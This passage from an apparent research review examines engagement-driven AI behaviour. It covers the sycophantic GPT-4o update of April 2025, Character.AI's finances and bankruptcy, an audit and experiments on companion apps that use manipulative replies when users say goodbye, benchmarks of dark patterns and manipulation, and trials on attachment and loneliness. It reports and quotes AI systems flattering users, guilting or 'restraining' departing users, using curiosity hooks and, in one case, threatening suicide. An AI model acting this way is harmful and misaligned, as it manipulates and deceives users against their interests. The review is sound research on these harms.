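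### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was strikingly sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

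OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

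This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a plausible cause of the flattery, because OpenAI acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, but how much they contributed is unknown.

Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

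Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that return visits influenced the decision. In early 2023, Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used it. Turley recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said the version known internally as HH won the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and did too much to keep the conversation going.

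In its own account, OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns" in such tests. The two accounts are compatible, since ratings influenced the model during training and return visits helped the company decide which finished version to release. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly to bring people back. But picking the version with the best return rate from a handful of candidates applies to whole models the same rule that Chai used for single replies.

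OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This defence is reasonable up to a point, since people do return to useful tools and a model that nobody returned to would probably be a bad one. But people also returned to HH, which flattered them, and the figure for return visits could not distinguish usefulness from flattery.

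Complaints from vocal users embarrassed OpenAI into reversing the update within days, despite the commercial incentive to increase engagement. This only partly corrected the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

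OpenAI then promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The new weighting would address the problem if OpenAI measured satisfaction by asking people months later whether ChatGPT had helped them, but not if it just counted how many still used it.

The next default model, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025 and flattered people less, and some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal put pressure on the people who had just reduced the flattery, even though it didn't require them to bring it back.

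OpenAI has also disappointed its most attached users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from people who preferred it to the newer, less warm model. The decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI cares about more than keeping attached users, because it had little to lose. By its own count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

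### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Long use is not enough to make a chatbot profitable. Character.AI's former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had over 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Yet its revenue was running at only a little over $30 million a year.

The company's current chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a court declaration after the October bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the figures, which the technology site 404 Media first reported. The table's 2026 averages are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

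| Monthly amount | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue in the best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources in the best month | 5.3 |
| Overall loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even the best month's revenue would not have covered the average monthly computing bill in 2026, the year with the lowest computing costs of the three. Character.AI had already moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. At $9.99 per subscriber, $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million users. This rough estimate ignores discounts and app-store fees, but it is well below the 5% ceiling for the category.

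Lawsuits over harm to young users added to Character.ai's losses. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without those legal costs. Other setbacks included the company's ban on open-ended chats between under-18s and its characters, and Disney's demand that it stop using Disney characters without permission.

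The bankruptcy therefore counts against the idea that a chatbot company profits from every extra minute of use. With so few subscribers, most of those 75-minute days earned little while using computing power that the company had to pay for. Character.AI still had a reason to pursue engagement, because heavy use was what it had to show investors, who valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Anand acknowledged that the company had not made revenue a priority before 2025. For much of its history, it could treat long chats as a sign of progress while investors covered the expense.

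A shortage of money then gave it new reasons to push users to pay. It added ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Koebler calls the later changes "enshittification", slang for making a product worse to get more out of its users. Weak revenue doesn't protect users, since a struggling company may treat them worse than a profitable one would. OpenAI, Google and Meta also have high computing costs, but they can cover them for longer with new investment or income from other products.

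Reports of the sale price range from $10 million to more than $32 million because they refer to different offers:

| Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|
| $20 million | Disney's bid for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims |
| $10 million | The opening offer for the app, from a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition |
| $24.7 million | The cash part of the same company's winning bid |
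| Over $32 million | That winning bid including its non-cash part |

The figures for the app come from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's bid is a separate transaction, so the two winning bids total a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company listed liabilities of $50 million to $100 million, so the sales may not cover what it owes.

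Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding only if Character.AI disclosed who was behind the bidder, and that Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors. The attorneys general of 42 states object to the sale, saying the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is not selling to a data buyer and that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the new owner.

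As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. The buyer plans to keep the app running, so it will take on the computing bills along with millions of users, few of whom pay.

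## Do companion apps manipulate people who try to leave?

People close a web page without a word, but some say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, which gives it a chance to reply. A company that earns more when users stay can use that reply to try to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often people say goodbye, checked how six companion apps respond, and ran three experiments on how the responses affect users.

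The researchers first searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" (got to go). Goodbyes appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Most conversations therefore contained no goodbye that the search could recognise.

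Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in more than half of the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to sign off. Some of the increase may occur because they searched whole conversations rather than just the endings, and a longer conversation has more places for a "bye" to appear. If the pattern is real, a tactic triggered by goodbyes will mostly reach the heaviest users.

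### The audit of six apps

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a chatbot. They then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Replies using it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
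| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 74 |
| Curiosity hook (fear of missing out) | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 12 |

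Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, and a few used more than one. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 2%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and the researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently.

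### Do the tactics work?

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion that the researchers built to resemble commercial companion apps. Participants then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the first five tactics in the table, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

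After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After the curiosity hook, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but each increased the number of messages, the number of words and the time spent.

People sent about 16 times as many messages after the hook as after the neutral farewell, but the ratio is this large only because they sent almost none after the neutral farewell. The hook added 82 seconds and about 15 words to the conversation. That is a large effect for a single sentence, but the delay is still short, and the experiment can't show whether such delays add up over months of use.

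The wording of the neutral farewell may also have exaggerated the effect. Jessie wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which closes a conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" almost requires an answer. No group received a harmless reply that also invited a response, such as an offer to save the chat. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of any unfinished exchange. Participants were also told to say goodbye, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave.

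A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the curiosity hook after five or 15 minutes of chat. It worked equally well after both, so it doesn't need much of a relationship to work. Fifteen minutes is still very short compared with the months some people spend with one companion. The experiment also didn't test the more emotional tactics, which might depend more on a bond.

### Why people stayed

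The researchers asked participants how curious, angry and guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a message changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

Curiosity partly explained the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger partly explained every tactic's effect on messages and words but not on time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

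In the second experiment, people who received the hook stayed longer than people who received the neutral farewell, even though both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally (averaging about 57 out of 100). This is good evidence that engagement can rise without people liking the product more.

The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68, but in the second experiment's analysis, this increase accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. In the first experiment, the same hook had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages. If its total effect was similar in the second experiment, curiosity as measured by the questionnaire explains less than a tenth of it.

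Politeness may explain more of the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after one of the tactics. About 75% said again that they wanted to leave, 43% replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively (a conversation could fall into more than one group). When the companion Jessie role-played grabbing one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying again to leave without being rude.

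The lack of guilt is weak evidence against De Freitas's caregiving theory, because he and his co-authors had expected little guilt in a single chat with a stranger.

### What the tactics cost a company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a companion from an invented company replied to a goodbye. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company deserved to be sued. The table shows these ratings beside the results of the first experiment.

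| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 31 |

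Emotional neglect is a poor tactic for a company because it gained the least time and put people off almost as much as restraint did. The curiosity hook gained the most time and had no measurable downside. Asking "You're leaving already?" was nearly as safe for the company, although it slightly raised a separate rating of the company's legal liability.

These reactions were to two lines of dialogue from a fictional app, so they can't be used to predict how many subscribers would cancel. The ranking is more useful than the numbers. A company that compared farewells by usage and complaints would probably choose the curiosity hook.

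### Are the companies doing it on purpose?

The audit doesn't show that anyone planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or the models themselves. As the previous section explained, training on users' reactions could produce clingy replies to a goodbye even if nobody wrote them.

Two results count against a deliberate plan to prolong chats. The two most common tactics in the audit, telling users they were leaving too soon and appealing to emotional neglect, were the two least effective in the experiment. Chai also used manipulative tactics least often of the five apps, even though it had published research on choosing replies that keep users talking. That comparison is shaky because the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

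Users also wrote many of the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a possessive vampire will naturally object when the user leaves. The company still decides which characters to show people, but the 59% rate on PolyBuzz may reflect popular taste in fiction more than the company's own writing. Replika's 31% is better evidence about a company, because Replika offers a single companion of its own design.

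A further problem is that the audit's users were simulated, although the study's abstract refers to "real farewells" and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes the audit as covering conversations "where users announced their intent to leave". GPT-4o wrote the user's side until the goodbye, with instructions to ask follow-up questions and keep the chat going. The goodbye then came at a fixed point, whatever the chatbot had just written. If the chatbot had just asked a question, its reply "I didn't even get an answer!" was true, and a person might well have said the same. Goodbyes at a natural stopping point might provoke fewer of these replies, while a longer relationship might provoke more.

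*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that this happens outside a laboratory but not how often.

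Whether intent matters depends partly on the definition of a dark pattern. The term originally referred to deliberate tricks in website design. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends it to manipulative or deceptive behaviour in a chatbot's replies, whether designed or accidental. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses a similarly broad definition: any interaction that nudges the user in a direction that puts the company's interest first.

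These broad definitions don't settle whether a company is to blame, but a company can't claim ignorance once researchers have published the problem. WIRED asked the companies for comment in *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, while Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not answer. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid these replies if it wants to.

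### Is the curiosity hook manipulation?

De Freitas and colleagues call all six tactics emotional manipulation, but some do not clearly meet the definition used earlier, which requires that a tactic bypass or exploit the user's reasoning.

Emotional neglect is the tactic that best fits the term "manipulation". "I need you!" exploits the user's concern for others, and the need is probably false. Pressure to respond is a milder case because it relies on the habit of answering when spoken to. Hosts say "You're leaving already?" without expecting guests to stay, so a single use is hardly manipulation. Restraint is closer to bullying, though it may be part of the story in a role-play that the user has chosen. A chatbot that ignores a goodbye may have failed to detect it.

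The curiosity hook, in which the companion tells a departing user that it has "one more thing" to say, is harder to judge than other tactics because the companion neither threatens the user nor claims to suffer. Reminding the user of an early train tomorrow is a favour, but the companion could include the reminder in the same message, and holding it back serves only to get a reply. The model may often have nothing to hold back, and make up the "one more thing" only after the user asks for it.

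One test of manipulation, suggested earlier, is whether the influence would still work if the user understood it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports a newer result: curiosity did less to keep people talking when they perceived manipulative intent. This suggests that the hook works partly because people don't see its purpose, so by this test it counts as manipulation when the agent is stalling. The announcement doesn't give the size of the effect. Neither it nor HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which advertised another talk in August, names a journal that has published the study.

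De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" the hook, but his own data are less clear. In the third experiment, people rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The hook didn't make them want to leave the app, but they could recognise it at least to some degree when prompted by a questionnaire, which people in the middle of a chat don't have.

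### What users notice

Shi and colleagues studied more directly whether people recognize dark patterns. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with one reply that contained a dark pattern and one that didn't, and asked which reply they preferred, what they noticed and who was responsible.

Participants readily objected to obvious breaches, such as a chatbot that posed as an authority, introduced sexual role-play, pried into private matters or seemed to be selling something. They often missed or excused flattery, politeness and long-windedness, because these looked like normal chatbot behaviour. Most people resisted replies they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants variously blamed the company, the model and the user.

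The side-by-side comparison should have made the patterns easier to spot, so people probably miss more of them in daily use. With 34 participants, the study provides better evidence about why people overlook a tactic than about how many do.

Older research on websites suggests the same. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. Public anger will therefore tend to remove the aggressive tactics first and leave the subtle ones.

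### General-purpose assistants

The audit covered only companion apps. For assistants such as ChatGPT, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which send many models the same messages and score the replies.

DarkBench, from 2025, tests for dark patterns, including sycophancy and bias towards the developer's brand. According to Shi and colleagues, its creators wrote example prompts, used a language model to produce more, and had another model judge the replies. INTIMA, the companionship behaviour benchmark mentioned earlier, tests whether replies reinforce a bond with the user or maintain a boundary.

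*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 were real messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and 647 were rewritten by language models from real ones. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, checked the replies against nine rules. One rule forbade engagement hooks, defined as anything that prolongs the chat, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and reminders that the chatbot is always available. Other rules covered flattery, claims to have emotions and failure to disclose being an AI.

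Of the four newest models tested, all released in September 2026, Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6-Astra in 19.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 34%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, broke them in 67.3%, the highest rate of all 26 models. Grok's improvement suggests that developers can reduce these behaviours quickly. More capable models did not always do better, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference.

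Huang and colleagues kept messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule, so the test is deliberately hard and these percentages do not describe ordinary conversations. They also sent the messages without a system prompt. Grok-4.7's good score is therefore weak evidence of how the companion Ani behaves, since Ani's persona could change the model's behaviour completely.

Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate for engagement hooks, and the gap between the best and worst models on that rule was more than 50 percentage points. Smaller differences are hard to trust. Two people judging the same replies for hooks agreed 95% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people only 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4, tested as an alternative judge, only 57.5%. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule. A follow-up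 question can be useful or an unwelcome attempt to prolong the conversation, depending on what the user wanted, and a judge that sees only one message has little evidence of what that was.

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer, unreleased conversations of two to five turns. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 20.1% of these checks and GPT-6-Astra in 24.0%. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, since one bad reply in a conversation counts as a failure. The two models still ranked first and second, so training on the opening messages, which had been public since May, doesn't fully explain their good results on those messages.

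*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models secret objectives in 1,000 scenarios and scored their use of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Encouraging dependency averaged between 2 and 3, while emotional blackmail averaged below 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest totals, and GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable. GPT-4o played the user and judged the results, so the scores can't show how real people would react. The scores are most relevant when a company writes a commercial goal into its system prompt, because the same model may behave well without one.

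None of these benchmarks was designed to test how a chatbot replies when a user says goodbye after a long conversation. Repeating the farewell audit on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with goodbyes from real chats, would show whether the problem extends beyond companion apps.

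## What do weeks of use do to attachment, loneliness and well-being?

The farewell experiments each covered a single chat, and the most effective tactic kept people from leaving for about a minute and a half. Many users talk to the same agent for months, long enough to grow attached to it or to see less of their friends. Several trials have followed people for weeks, and their results depend heavily on when the researchers measured loneliness and what the comparison group was doing.

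Using AI for company is common, but most people who do it do so rarely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a companion app.

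Counting messages gives a much lower figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The figures are compatible, because someone who confided in ChatGPT once last year counts fully in the survey but adds almost nothing to the message count.

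### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk's team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to vary how strongly a model acts as if it wants a relationship with the user. This behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

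$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking reply in each pair. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the other replies more likely. They then ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), 0.5 and 1.

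A written instruction such as "be a little warmer" doesn't specify an exact amount of warmth, and a user can undo it by asking for another tone. In simulated tests, these user requests moved models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. Because the steering strength, λ, is a number, researchers can also raise it in equal steps and plot a dose-response curve, which can reveal a peak that a comparison of one warm and one cold chatbot would miss.

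Turning up the dial for relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% as the dose went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more.

### Four weeks of conversation

The 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (their own emotional well-being or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later.

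The table shows how ratings of the relationship-seeking models (doses of 0.5 and 1) differed from those of the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), averaged over the trial.

| Rating, on a 100-point scale | Difference |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
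| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpful | No clear difference |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time, and the rest from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

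Appeal and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley and suggest that heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. A company that wanted people to become attached to its chatbot would therefore make it moderately relationship-seeking.

Sadness at the end of each week ("separation distress") rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of the increase may be ordinary sadness at finishing something pleasant, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

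The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Relationship-seeking models did not get more goodbyes on average, partly because people also often said goodbye to the coldest model. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

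Memory made little difference, which is surprising because Replika sells "full memory" as a subscription benefit. Even people whose model had no memory thought it remembered more when it was relationship-seeking. Four weeks may be too short for real memory to matter much.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with an addiction can want a drug more while enjoying it less. Kirk's team measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by separation distress. They then sorted participants by how each measure changed over the month.

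| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. That claim is too strong. Separation distress rose for about two-thirds of participants, largely because the trial was ending, so the 23% would include many people who were upset about the trial ending and had also become slightly bored.

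Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11 people. The first result was only just convincing (*p* = 0.025 on a one-sided test).

The trial can't show whether wanting to talk to the model would have changed how much people used it, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it. However, participants who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later.

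The shrinking gap in engagement matters for preference training because raters usually judge a single reply or a short conversation, and relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing early on. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate its appeal to users in their fourth week almost threefold. Collecting ratings after a month would weaken the incentive to make models relationship-seeking but not remove it, because people still found these models more engaging. Return visits could be an even worse guide to appeal if they reflect how much users want to come back more than how much they like the model.

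Developers do seem to have moved in this direction. Kirk's team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. If scores had kept rising at the same rate, the median would have reached the most appealing dose, 0.5, about seven months later. But the trend may not have continued. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, broke rules against flattering people, claiming emotions and similar behavior far less often than Grok-3 had.

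### Well-being after a month

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to either. The margin of error for emotional health was ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out even a small average benefit or harm compared with a colder chatbot. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

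The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did about as well as people who had only one session, and the policy group did slightly better than both. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a possible benefit rather than suffering direct harm. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions.

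### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In Kirk's trial, the schedule limited how long people talked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which people used a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, gave participants ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. The results cover the 981 of 2,539 recruits who finished.

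Voice increased the time people spent with the chatbot, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Yet with time spent held constant, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot, was low throughout. After the first week it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

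Controlling for time makes this result hard to interpret. Random assignment makes the text and voice groups alike at the start, but people then chose how long to talk, and the voice led them to talk for longer. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice but more than most text users chose, so comparing people who spent the same time means comparing keener text users with ordinary voice users. The adjustment also leaves out any harm the voice might do by keeping people talking for longer.

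The researchers also took their first measurement of dependence a week into the trial and controlled for that score, so the result would largely exclude any effect voice had in the first week.

About 47% of the text model's messages expressed empathy, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice, so text wasn't clearly the least human-like option. The trial is good evidence that an engaging voice increases use, but it doesn't show that making an agent more human-like protects people from dependence.

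People who used ChatGPT more finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavier use may have caused this, but lonely people may also have chosen to use it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which only partly solves the problem because it doesn't account for events during the trial. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chats did them no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

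On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either decline. A holiday or a change of season could also have caused the declines.

A later analysis of this trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences about whom to confide in towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This can be reconciled with the original finding that people assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own, because a person can come to prefer confiding in a chatbot without being distressed when it is unavailable.

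Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people said whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, and were then assigned one at random. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. They rated AI support as better than human support only if they had asked for an AI.

### The few who use ChatGPT for emotional support

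The average participant in Fang's trial used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over 28 days. According to Character.AI's former chief executive, its average user spent that long in two days. The trial's average results, drawn from light users, could easily fail to reflect what happens to heavy users.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion study to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for these heavy users in OpenAI's own data. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional content, such as loneliness, affection and pet names. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, a few in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed flat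 or fell, but a small group's rose.

The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey shown in ChatGPT. A minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so the exact proportions are not a reliable guide to users in general.

In everyday use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people could not choose the mode, text conversations were generally more emotional. The difference is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice when they can. Usage logs alone could therefore mislead a company into thinking that voice caused the emotion.

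In the trial, Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total usage time, and those in the highest tenths became more dependent and socialised less. Participants in the top tenth had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, the condition closest to a commercial companion.

### Relief after a chat

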